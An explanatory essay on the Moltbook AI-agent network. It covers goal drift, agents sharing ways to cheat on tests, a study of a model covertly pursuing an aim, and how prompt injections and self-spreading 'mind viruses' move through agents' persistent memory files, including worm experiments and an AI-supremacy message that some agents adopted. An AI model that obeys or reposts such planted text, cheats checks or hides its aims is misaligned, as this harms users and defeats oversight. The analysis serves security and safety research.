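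He also notes that these topics became rarer after the outage, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Manifestos against humanity, for example, fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But the phrase "my human", which he attributes to the site's instructions, fell more steeply than talk of consciousness or Crustafarianism, so the decline may show only that these topics went out of fashion.

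People staged some of what made Moltbook famous, and the better evidence for this comes from tracing particular posts. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. There is also strong evidence of scripted activity. Ning Li found that four accounts had written 32.4% of all the comments in his data up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

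An account on Moltbook could therefore be an agent acting on its own, an agent whose owner told it what to write, or a script with no language model behind it, and the public data doesn't show which. This weakens the negative findings, because a script can't be influenced by what it reads or hold a conversation. If enough accounts were scripts, the site would look unsocial whatever the real agents were doing. But in the tests by Li and colleagues, the whole spread of results matched the chance baseline, not just the average, so a large effect on a sizeable minority of accounts should have been visible. The uncertainty about accounts weakens the positive findings at least as much, because what looks like coordination among hundreds of agents may be one owner with hundreds of accounts.

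### What happens when the central agents are removed?

The same difficulty affects research on the network's fragility. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) used 235,572 posts and 1.5 million comments to map 39,924 accounts, linking two accounts if one had commented on the other's post. A core of 343 accounts, 0.9% of the total, was far more densely connected than the rest. The researchers then deleted accounts from the map and measured how many of the others were still connected in a single group.

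| Accounts deleted | At random | Most commented-on first | Those that commented on the most accounts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

The percentages are shares of the original connected group. Deleting 20% of the accounts at random left 78% of the group connected, close to the maximum possible of about 80%. Deleting the accounts that had commented most widely broke up the group much more. Sodano and colleagues conclude that agents that start many interactions do more to hold the network together than agents that merely attract attention.

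But they don't describe removing any spam, and one account in their data had written 120,969 comments, about 8% of the total. The accounts that keep the network connected probably include scripts that commented on every new post. Deleting those accounts would break many links but end few exchanges.

A map of comments is also a poor guide to how information travels on a shared scratchpad, because agents can read each other's posts without a chain of comments connecting them. If the most active accounts had really vanished, the remaining agents could still have read the board. To stop a harmful message from spreading, an operator would have to remove the message itself, and banning the best-connected accounts might achieve little.

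### Harmful advice and how agents answered it

Manik and Wang (2026) examined 39,026 Moltbook posts for *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook: Risky Instruction Sharing and Norm Enforcement*. According to a summary by Zerhoudi and colleagues, about 18% of the posts contained language meant to get other agents to do something, and toxic replies were rare. Manik and Wang took this as a sign that the agents regulated themselves, somewhat as human communities do.

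The 18% includes requests such as "try this" and "upvote me", so it is not a rate of harmful advice. Ning Li cites a more worrying figure from the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, which found that 2.6% of the content it examined contained prompt injection, meaning text placed for an agent to read and treat as an instruction. Neither figure measures how many agents obeyed.

The larger dataset casts doubt on the idea that agents policed each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that public posts containing passwords, access keys and discussions of how to attack computer systems stayed up. Voting did nothing to suppress this material, since only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments ever received a downvote. Some agents may well have replied to bad advice with warnings, which a count of votes would miss, but such warnings can't have been common because comments rarely disagreed with the post above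 them. A lack of toxic replies may only reflect how politely these models write.

### What did change the agents' behaviour

Some changes to the instruction files that agents fetched from Moltbook visibly affected their behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of these files and identified six changes over the 40 days they studied. When the site imposed a firm rule, such as a limit on how often an agent could post, behaviour changed immediately. General encouragement to upvote good posts or stay on topic had no visible effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist agents followed on each visit. A redesign of that checklist after 1 March halved the number of posts per day.

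The instructions may also explain some of what looked like a culture. Holtz found "my human" in about 9% of messages and noted that human social media has nothing like it. The site's own file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", so thousands of them could have started using the phrase separately rather than picking it up from each other's posts.

A change to one central file affected the whole population within days, while contact between agents had no measurable effect on what they later wrote. This is some evidence that putting many agents on one board is not enough to make them act together. It is weaker evidence about agents that need something from each other, because Moltbook's agents had no common task and lost nothing by ignoring every other post.

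In a later case, in June 2026, thousands of agents began using a small public wiki to help one another pass a timed test, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) reproduced most of the group's structure, including how agents gathered on particular pages and chose their names, using simple models in which each agent copies whatever it happens to see. They could test this because the wiki's record preserves what each agent could see before it wrote. Researchers studying Moltbook had only the agents' posts, so they had to guess what the agents had read.

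## Can current agents plan and pursue goals, and does the danger depend on it?

Most critics of the alarm over Moltbook argued that the agents had no aims of their own and so had nothing to coordinate about. This argument mixes four separate claims: that people direct the agents, that the agents imitate forum posts and science fiction, that they keep no aim from one session to the next, and that they plan too poorly to carry an aim out. The evidence supports some of these much better than others. The argument also depends on the assumption that a network can do harm only if its agents have goals, but several of the harms people worry about don't require goals.

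### The sceptics' case

Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which builds agent systems for businesses, made the first claim most bluntly. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage from MIT Technology Review in which Greyling said that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". The magazine called the site "more puppetry than autonomy". The science writer Joelle Renstrom was more careful in WBUR's *Moltbook wants you to believe its AI acts independently. It doesn’t*. She accepted that OpenClaw is agentic, meaning that it acts without waiting for each prompt, but denied that it is autonomous and wrote that actual autonomy "remains both a myth and a marketing ploy". Her reason was that the inclination to post about a subject still comes from a person.

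Muldowney and colleagues, like Ethan Mollick, made the second claim, calling the agents' imitation of Reddit "at best interactive fiction". Vijoy Pandey of Outshift, a part of Cisco, told MIT Technology Review that the agents were "pattern-matching their way through trained social media behaviors" (reported in Business Today, 2026). He also argued that their conversations lacked shared goals, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moltbook’s Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics*.

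Scott Alexander made most of the case for the third and fourth claims, although he found the site more interesting than the others did. After its first weekend, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* that the agents were "much better at founding things than continuing them". Three days in, he found many abandoned projects, most of which had attracted nobody except the agent that started them.

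These claims explain nearly everything that frightened people about Moltbook, and they don't depend on any theory about what goes on inside a model. An owner's prompt starts the agent, the manifesto it writes comes from its training data, and then other text fills its context window. This explanation also fits the later finding that agents' posts did not measurably change after they had commented on other posts. The opposing camp sometimes judged too quickly. For example, the roundup *Welcome to Moltbook* dismissed the idea that AIs would lack goals as "already clearly wrong", without separating goals that people assign from goals that agents have of their own.

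### Do people direct the agents?

Greyling's version is too strong. OpenClaw's timer wakes an agent whether or not its owner has sent anything, and the agent then decides what to read and write. But owners do shape the result through a file describing how the agent should behave, as Cohney, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* (2026). An owner who wants the agent to found a religion can write the whole religion into that file. Cohney thought people were probably behind the most viral posts, and that the less popular ones were more organic.

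Alexander searched for owners who had disclosed their prompts and found only a handful. Most of the prompts were some variant of "go viral" or "post something provocative". That sample is too small to describe the site, but it shows that an owner can ask for attention and leave the model to pick the subject, the argument and the words.

The same division of labour exists in more serious work, where people chose research tasks for OpenAI's agents and the agents chose the steps. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

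So people do mostly assign agents their tasks, as the first claim says, but agents mostly decide how to do them. An agent asked to pass a test may cheat, and one asked for a popular post may write a false one, though nobody asked for either. Human direction therefore gives some reassurance that agents won't take up projects unprompted, but much less that they will complete assigned projects in ways people want.

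### Does imitation make it unreal?

Alexander proposed asking whether an agent's post has real causes and real effects, which avoids the question of what the agent really feels or wants. Suppose an agent complains that it hates working on its owner's cryptocurrency site. The complaint has real causes if the agent does work on such a site and is more likely to complain when the project has many bugs. It has real effects if the agent becomes more likely to choose a shop when its owner later offers a choice between a shop and a cryptocurrency site. Similarly, a religion on Moltbook that forbids using tools on the Sabbath has real effects if its members' owners find their work delayed one day a week.

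By this test, an agent can pretend to do something and also really do it. Alexander pointed out that an agent that pretends to write a program, and produces one that runs, has written a program. This holds even if, as one well-known theory claims, everything a chatbot does is role-play, including acting as a helpful assistant.

He judged Moltbook "not too real yet". One agent thanked another for a workflow that had ended its weeks-long design debates, but it had made the story up, since all the agents were only a few weeks old. Another called a strike for 1 March, and two agents offered to join. He found one modest exception, in which an agent offered others a dollar in cryptocurrency to review a product and post about it, and at least one appeared to have done the work and been paid.

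The second claim therefore explains the posts well, but it is weak evidence that the agents are safe. An agent that imitates a conspirator in a forum post does no damage beyond the post, but the same agent may have access to its owner's email and bank account. Alexander suspected that if the agents became more competent, their fake plotting would converge on real plotting unless their safety training stopped them. He didn't know whether the training would, since the role-play might be too different from ordinary chat for it to work.

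### Can an agent stick to a goal?

Researchers have tested this most directly with goals that people assign. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate an agent's effort from its ability. They measured goal-directedness as

(*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is the agent's average score on a task, *R*₀ is the score that random actions would earn, and *R*\* is the score the agent could reach if it made full use of the skills it shows in simpler tests. An agent that does its best scores 1, even if its best is poor.

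In one task, the agent had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors. It could measure each block repeatedly and average the results. The score was the fraction of the possible improvement over random choices that the agent achieved, given its measuring skill. If random choices give a 15 cm tower and the agent's skill allows 17 cm, a 16 cm tower scores 0.5. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

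These results date from March and April 2025, and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out the reasoning models of the time because they kept inventing the environment's replies. A newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that an agent coped well when the researchers altered a task without making it harder. But its behaviour was still affected by cues that looked like goals and had nothing to do with the task, and a public message board will contain plenty of such cues.

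An agent may also start with the right goal and drift from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this goal drift by putting agents in charge of a fund in a simulated stock market. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context window, set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then received news stories and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no instruction to switch. The drift score measures how far the share of the budget put into suitable stocks falls between a run without this pressure and a run with it. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

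All four models drifted to some extent. When the system prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, meaning that most of the money that should have gone into profitable stocks went elsewhere or stayed unspent. A more emphatic prompt greatly reduced the drift. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

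Newer models drift much less in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using emphatic prompts. Over 30 rounds of pressure, none of the newer models showed more than minor fluctuations, while the older GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The team then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 rounds. The system prompt still stated the original goal, but the context also contained a long record of an agent ignoring it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, usually further than before. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude generally identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version with a long temporary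 goal.

This is the single-agent experiment most relevant to shared scratchpads, because a model that resisted 30 rounds of argument followed another agent's example. But it probably overstates the danger. The newer model received the earlier run as the history of its own task, which is likely to carry more weight than another agent's post. All the takeovers under pressure started from the same run. In the harder version, some of the apparent drift was inaction, as several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. Menon and colleagues also ran a version in a simulated emergency room, and found that the effect of inherited history depended heavily on the setting.

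The third claim therefore needs amending, since an agent's notes can carry an aim over to its next session. Alexander guessed that the few lasting projects on Moltbook continued for reasons like this, such as a standing prompt to keep working on the same religion. One agent, Eudaemon_0, learned of an Islamic distinction between sincerity and showing off when another agent mentioned it, and then brought it up everywhere. Alexander suspected that a messaging app was keeping the other agent's words permanently in Eudaemon_0's prompt. A shared scratchpad can carry an aim over to many agents at once, including the newly arrived "blank slate" agents that Clark asked about.

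### How large a task can an agent finish?

Claims that language models cannot plan often rest on tests from 2023 and 2024. Everitt and colleagues cite several papers from that period, including *LLMs Still Can't Plan*, that found models lacked basic planning ability. Those papers are now mostly out of date. By spring 2025, the leading models in Everitt and colleagues' own tests were nearly perfect at comparing arrangements of up to five blocks and choosing the best. Recent tests use much longer tasks.

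The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do many software tasks and records how long each takes. It then runs the AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

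Claude Opus 4.5, the model Alexander had in mind, had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes when METR first measured it in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and the chart reached 16 hours after METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that METR published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, says the new version puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

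METR has doubts about its own estimates. It warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable on the set of tasks it used until November, because the best models had solved too many of the hardest ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, its estimate for the same GPT-5 model rose by 55%.

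Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that the main problem with these systems is reliability, which a 50% success threshold doesn't address. At 80% success, the horizon of Opus 4.5 fell to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Failures also compound over a plan with several stages. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each of five stages gets through all five about 3% of the time. With an 80% chance per stage, it does so about 33% of the time.

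That is more reassuring about one agent than about a large number of them. If attempts were independent, a hundred at 3% each would very probably include a success, but in METR's data, attempts by the same model seem far from independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies helps only with the mixed group. On the tasks where every copy fails, an agent needs something new in its context, which a shared scratchpad could supply.

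Other evidence suggests that real work is much harder for agents than METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own research work to estimate how long a task agents can complete 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart would give lengths more than thirty times greater. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist who knows it may be up to ten times faster.

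Agents also do worse when nobody can check success automatically. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another METR experiment, six models each had up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already heavily optimised. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that, more broadly in METR's tests, agents often beat people on small budgets but fall behind as budgets and difficulty grow.

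None of these figures measures how well agents work together. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that "None of our tasks involve interacting with other autonomous agents". METR expected such interaction to make tasks harder. Alexander applied the measure too broadly when he asked how agents with a four-hour horizon could organise a strike a month ahead. The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and METR denies that it shows how long an agent can keep going. An agent that wakes on a timer and reads the note "strike on 1 March" has an easy task that day. A strike depends more on a lasting note and agents disposed to obey it than on a long horizon.

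He predicted that Moltbook might gradually become real as horizons lengthened. Horizons grew several-fold between February and the autumn, but the site lost more than 90% of its active agents. This is weak evidence against his prediction, though owners may have just lost interest. Elsewhere, OpenAI's agents kept projects going for several days in mid-2026.

So the fourth claim is still largely true of open-ended projects that require judgement, but it is out of date for well-defined software work. It is also the claim most likely to become false as models improve.

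### Whose goal is it?

An *assigned goal* comes from an owner, a developer or the scoring of a task. Nearly all the experiments above concern assigned goals. A *borrowed goal* comes from something another agent wrote. The takeovers that Menon and colleagues describe come close to this, since the newer models picked up a direction nobody had instructed them to follow. A goal is the agent's *own* if it comes from training and persists across different prompts and contexts, even when the agent is instructed to do something else.

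There is much less evidence that agents have goals of their own. Everitt and colleagues did not test for such goals, but they warn that training might give a model background aims, such as finishing quickly, that compete with its assigned task. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Claude 3 Opus covertly pursued an aim even though its prompt contained no strong goal. This makes it hard to claim that models never have goals of their own, but the study covers one model in an artificial setting and does not show that many agents share a lasting aim.

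Behaviour alone can also mislead observers about an agent's goals. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had an agent pursue profit for 15 rounds and then rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The goal was left over from the earlier instruction, and the record of the agent's own trades probably kept it going. An observer who saw only the new prompt and the trades might conclude instead that the agent had a stubborn desire for money.

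### Which harms need goals?

The table shows whether each of the sceptics' claims, if it were true, would prevent a given harm.

| Harm | People direct the agents | Agents only imitate | No aim outlasts a session | Agents plan poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text spreads | No | No | No | No |
| Herding | No | No | No | No |
| Joint cheating on a task | No | No | No, each run has the same task | Only if the task is hard |
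| Sustained conspiracy | Yes, unless a person assigns the aim | Not by itself | Yes, unless shared notes preserve the aim | Yes, for now |

Text can spread without anyone wanting it to, as a chain letter does when enough readers copy it. If agents tend to repeat a certain kind of post, those posts will multiply on a shared scratchpad, whatever the agents' owners have asked them to do. A tendency to imitate makes this worse, so the sceptics' second claim is a reason for more concern here.

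Herding occurs when agents follow each other instead of their own information. Suppose each agent privately checks which of two software packages is safe, and each check is right two times in three. The first two agents post their results. If they agree, a third agent should side with them even if its own check gave the opposite result, because two checks outweigh one. Every later agent is in the same position. One time in nine, the first two are both wrong and the whole group installs the unsafe package, although most of the agents' private checks were right. This can happen even when each agent is sensibly doing an ordinary assigned task. Real agents may not give each other's posts that much weight, and on Moltbook they mostly seem not to have.

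Harms that don't depend on agents having goals may be easier to stop. A chain letter, for example, doesn't rewrite itself to get past a filter. If an operator deletes the harmful post, or makes the agents check for themselves before they read the board, that may well end the problem. Goals matter most when somebody tries to intervene, because an agent with a goal may look for another way to reach it when the first is blocked.

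Agents can cheat together even if their only goals are the ones they were assigned. Suppose a developer gives a thousand agents the same test and scores them automatically. One agent finds a way to get the task marked as done without doing it, and posts the method. The others can use it because they have the same assignment. The agents don't need loyalty to one another or a plan that outlasts a single run, since each new agent gets the same task and can read the note. If the developer closes the loophole, the next agents still have a reason to look for another. Greyling's claim that people directed everything the agents did would still be true in this case.

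A sustained conspiracy requires far more. Many agents would have to share an aim that nobody assigned them, keep it through many runs, hide it from the people in charge, and divide up a long plan that no automatic test could score. Current agents are weak at almost every part of this, and the sceptics are right that nothing on Moltbook came close. It would be easier if a person assigned the aim, because the agents would only have to follow instructions. It would also be easier if the aim stayed on the scratchpad as text, because each new agent could adopt it from there and no single agent would have to remember it. But agents would then have to keep adopting an aim that conflicts with their own instructions. In Menon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 consistently refused to do this, while several other models from the same period did not.

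## How can harmful instructions spread through a shared memory?

Language models can't reliably separate instructions from information, so harmful text can spread even among agents that have no goals of their own. The owner's request, the agent's notes, a web page and another agent's post all arrive as text in the same context window. A *prompt injection*, which is text planted for an agent to obey, exploits this. For example, an owner might ask an agent to summarise an email that contains a hidden request to forward the owner's files. If the injection works, the agent forwards them.

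The damage a harmful instruction can cause depends on what the agent can access and do. Simon Willison calls the worst combination the "lethal trifecta". Platformer explains it as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. OpenClaw agents have all three.

A network adds a new kind of risk when an agent that obeys an injected instruction also writes it somewhere other agents will read it. Prompt injection alone doesn't require a network, because a thousand isolated agents that read the same web page could all obey an instruction on it.

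### Poisoned memory

A chatbot without memory between conversations forgets any injected instructions when the conversation ends. An agent with lasting notes can save those instructions and read them back days later, even after the original page or post is gone, which is called *memory poisoning*. Sailesh Mishra and Sean Morgan of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that the planted text can arrive in pieces that each look harmless and take effect only when the agent later puts them together.

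An agent can also trust text more because it is in the agent's own notes. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) describes this as outside text turning into "internal false beliefs". In a test in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an agent compared a document from an outside server with its own notes before trusting it. The document passed the check because the planted instruction was already in the notes.

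Operators can filter what agents save, delete old entries, or keep the notes from different sessions apart. However, according to *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026), a subtle planted entry is hard to tell from an ordinary one, and strict limits also remove context that the agent needs.

### Text that makes its readers repost it

A self-spreading prompt is an injection that directs the agent to copy the injected text into its own output. It also includes something that makes the agent treat the text as an instruction, and usually a payload, which is the instruction to do something harmful.

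Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this kind of spread in 2024 with Morris II, named after a worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the test used a closed set of email assistants and 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. The assistants stored incoming mail automatically and looked up old messages when drafting new ones. A poisoned message could therefore reach the model without anyone clicking, and go out again in the next email. In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. At that rate, each compromised assistant would have to send more than five messages, on average, for their number to grow.

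### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists call the average number of new cases that each case causes the reproduction number, *R*. An outbreak tends to grow if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. On a shared scratchpad, each copy of a harmful note counts as a case. Suppose agents read a copy *r* times an hour and it stays up for *h* hours, which makes *r* × *h* reads. If each reader obeys with probability *p*, and a reader that obeys reposts the note with probability *s*, then

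*R* = *r* × *h* × *p* × *s*.

Suppose each copy of a note is read 20 times an hour, 2% of readers obey it, and half of those repost it. Each copy then produces 0.2 new copies an hour. If a moderator removes every copy after four hours, *R* is 0.8, and one planted note leads to an average of five copies, including the original (1/(1 − 0.8) = 5), before the chain ends. If copies stay up for ten hours, *R* is 2, and the tenth generation contains about a thousand copies on average. The only difference between the two cases is how long copies stay up, and *R* passes 1 when that exceeds five hours.

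Poisoned memory makes this worse. Suppose the half that repost the note also save it among their own instructions, visit the board every four hours, and post it on every visit for two days. Each then produces 12 copies instead of one. Even if the moderator still removes every copy after four hours, *R* rises from 0.8 to 9.6. Deleting posts from the board no longer stops the spread, because the agents keep posting new copies from their private notes.

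The simple formula leaves out several things that would slow the spread, most importantly limited attention. If reads fade in inverse proportion to a post's age, as comments did on Moltbook, a note that gets 20 reads in its first hour gets only 66 in its first ten, so *R* is 0.66 instead of 2. *R* would take about 55 hours to reach 1. Copies also compete with each other for reads, because an agent that reads twenty posts per visit still reads twenty when there are more copies.

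Readers may also become resistant. If *R* starts at 2, the outbreak stops growing once half the readers either already hold the note or have learned to reject it. Models also differ in how often they obey the note. An average rate of 2% could mean that a fifth of the agents obey 10% of the time and the rest never do. The note would start spreading just as fast, but it could never infect more than that fifth. It could infect many more if nearly all the agents ran on the same susceptible model.

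Even when *R* is 2, a single planted note has about a one in five chance of dying out, because the agents that read the first few copies may happen not to follow the instructions.

### Early experiments

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, derived a similar threshold for a harmful image, rather than text, spreading among agents that chat in pairs. In each round, half the agents ask questions and half answer, and an agent carrying the image can pass it on only when asking. Each attempt succeeds with probability β, so a carrier infects about β/2 others per round at the start of an outbreak. A carrier loses the image with probability γ per round, so it keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average. The reproduction number is therefore β/(2γ), and the image dies out if β is at most 2γ. Otherwise, the share of agents carrying it settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

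γ depends on memory. Each agent kept a fixed number of recent images and discarded the oldest, so a longer memory meant slower recovery and a higher *R*. Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents, all running the model LLaVA-1.5, and put the image in the memory of one. Nearly all were infected within 27 to 31 rounds. According to their formula, with perfect transmission and no recovery, infecting a billion would take only about 14 rounds more. But the agents had to talk to a random partner every round, and the team had designed the image to work on the one model they all shared.

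*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested whether harmful instructions could spread between agents through text. Groups of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. Infecting every agent took 4.7 turns on average with 10 agents and about 10.7 turns with 50. Lee and Tiwari took this as a sign that infection becomes more efficient in larger groups, but any exponential process reaches five times as many agents in much less than five times as many turns.

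The researchers' memory system determined whether the infection spread. It recalled only the three memories that ranked highest for importance, relevance and recency, and a model rated their importance. GPT-4o rated the infectious text at 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after about three turns. When the researchers altered the text to influence the rating, it scored 10 and spread to the whole group. A memory that discards unimportant text can therefore be a good defence, but not if the text can affect its own ranking.

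### Tests on agents with lasting memory

These early attacks mostly passed through messages and did not survive a restart. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports one that survives by using files that agents load automatically when they start. It moved between different agent programs without changes. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrated a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw that needed only one message to infect an agent. One route of infection succeeded in 82% of attempts across all the models tested, but the malicious text degraded as models passed it on, which limited how far it could spread.

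*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative tests. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns. One agent could only send messages, and its prompt promoted a cause. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its final notes clearly argued for that cause.

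A message about AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents that adopted the message stopped coding and tried to make it permanent in the project's files. Serious actions were rarer, and agents tried to contact a system outside the project in only one of 20 trials. The spread also depended heavily on the original agent. Few agents adopted the message when the original agent could reach only one other, which would then have to persuade the rest.

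A second experiment tested whether text could keep spreading through a longer chain of agents. An infected agent talked to a new one, and the researchers then wiped the new agent's conversation, so that it had only its files when it met the next agent. They used automated search and found a text that spread for each of four payloads, which ranged from a harmless advertisement to deleting the user's files. The average infection rate stayed roughly steady after the second meeting. If each meeting infects the new agent with probability *p*, each infected agent must meet more than 1/*p* others for the infection to grow.

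How often the text spread depended heavily on where the agent stored it. The file that tells an OpenClaw-style agent how to behave goes into the model's prompt at the start of every session. Agents that saved the text in that file infected the next agent 55% of the time, so two meetings per agent would be enough for the number of infected agents to grow. Agents that saved it in another file succeeded 17% of the time and would need about six meetings. In most of those failures, the agent started a new session and never tried to pass the text on.

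Papadopoulos and colleagues created conditions that favoured the attacker, because most agents woke with little to do and a partner waiting to talk. Agents with tasks often got distracted and forgot to spread the text. Telling agents they were on a social network made them more suspicious. When the team repeated the search in a small imitation of Moltbook, they found no text that could spread through ordinary posts. Unrelated posts diluted the effect of the texts they tried, and infected agents reposted only weak versions. A moderately successful attempt on Gemini 3 Flash relied partly on conventional malware that replaced the agent's instruction file.

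### Has it happened outside a test?

People have tried to write prompts that spread themselves from agent to agent, but nobody appears to have documented one that kept spreading outside a test. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts made on Moltbook between its launch and 18 March 2026. After removing one large spam campaign, they identified about 2,000 posts, from about 400 accounts, written to make readers pass something on.

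The most prominent attempt advertised a forum and asked readers to keep repeating the invitation. A few agents did, but seven accounts that posted in sync produced most of the copies, and when they stopped, the other agents soon stopped too. This means *R* was above zero but well below 1. Crustafarianism, the joke religion, came closest to an exception, because activity continued for a little while after its main promoter slowed down. But it was also famous among humans, some of whom may have sent their agents to join. Other agents wrote fewer than ten posts repeating its installation instructions.

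The search began with keywords, so it could have missed subtler text, and it doesn't cover anything after March. Moltbook was also a poor place to look for self-spreading text, because an attacker could reach every agent there by flooding the site with posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect such text to be more useful against a company's internal agents, where only a few read anything from outside and the attacker needs them to pass the instruction on to the others. It would also be hard to remove, because unless the operator cleaned most of the infected agents at once, the rest could reinfect them.

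### Do newer models solve the problem?

Many newer models resist better, and some resist almost completely. In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread harmful payloads even when they were already in its own instruction file. The team also searched specifically for a text that would spread among Sonnet agents and found none. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. Both lead authors were in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so independent confirmation that a Claude model did best would be useful.

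Greater capability does not always protect a model, however. GPT-5.4 resisted the AI supremacy message in the coding project, but it was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to payloads that contained a request for action. Lee and Tiwari found in 2024 that when attacks on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model had ignored them, while GPT-3.5 more often made mistakes in the harmful task. But once an attack worked, GPT-4o carried it out more accurately than GPT-3.5.

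Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agent's instructions helped even more than using a better model, and it stopped all four payloads. The team then tested more than 150 new texts against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the warning in place, and none got past the first new agent. Sometimes the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the text, so resistance can spread too.

*R* falls in direct proportion to obedience. If a note gets a steady 20 reads an hour for ten hours, and half the readers that obey it repost it, cutting obedience from 2% to 0.2% cuts *R* from 2 to 0.2. But *R* returns to 2 if the note stays up ten times as long or is read ten times as often. The next table shows how long a note must stay up for *R* to reach 1. The last column assumes that reads decline as a note ages, the way comments did on Moltbook.

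| Readers that obey | 20 reads every hour | 20 reads in the first hour, then fading |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 hours | 55 hours |
| 1% | 10 hours | 11 months |
| 0.2% | 50 hours | Never, in practice |
| 0.02% | 3 weeks | Never, in practice |

On a busy discussion site where old posts quickly drop out of view, making agents slightly more resistant to harmful instructions could be enough to stop the instructions from spreading. The same improvement would help less with a shared file that every agent loads when it starts, because new agents keep reading the old entries. Companies that want to limit self-spreading text should probably worry more about these files than about chat between agents.

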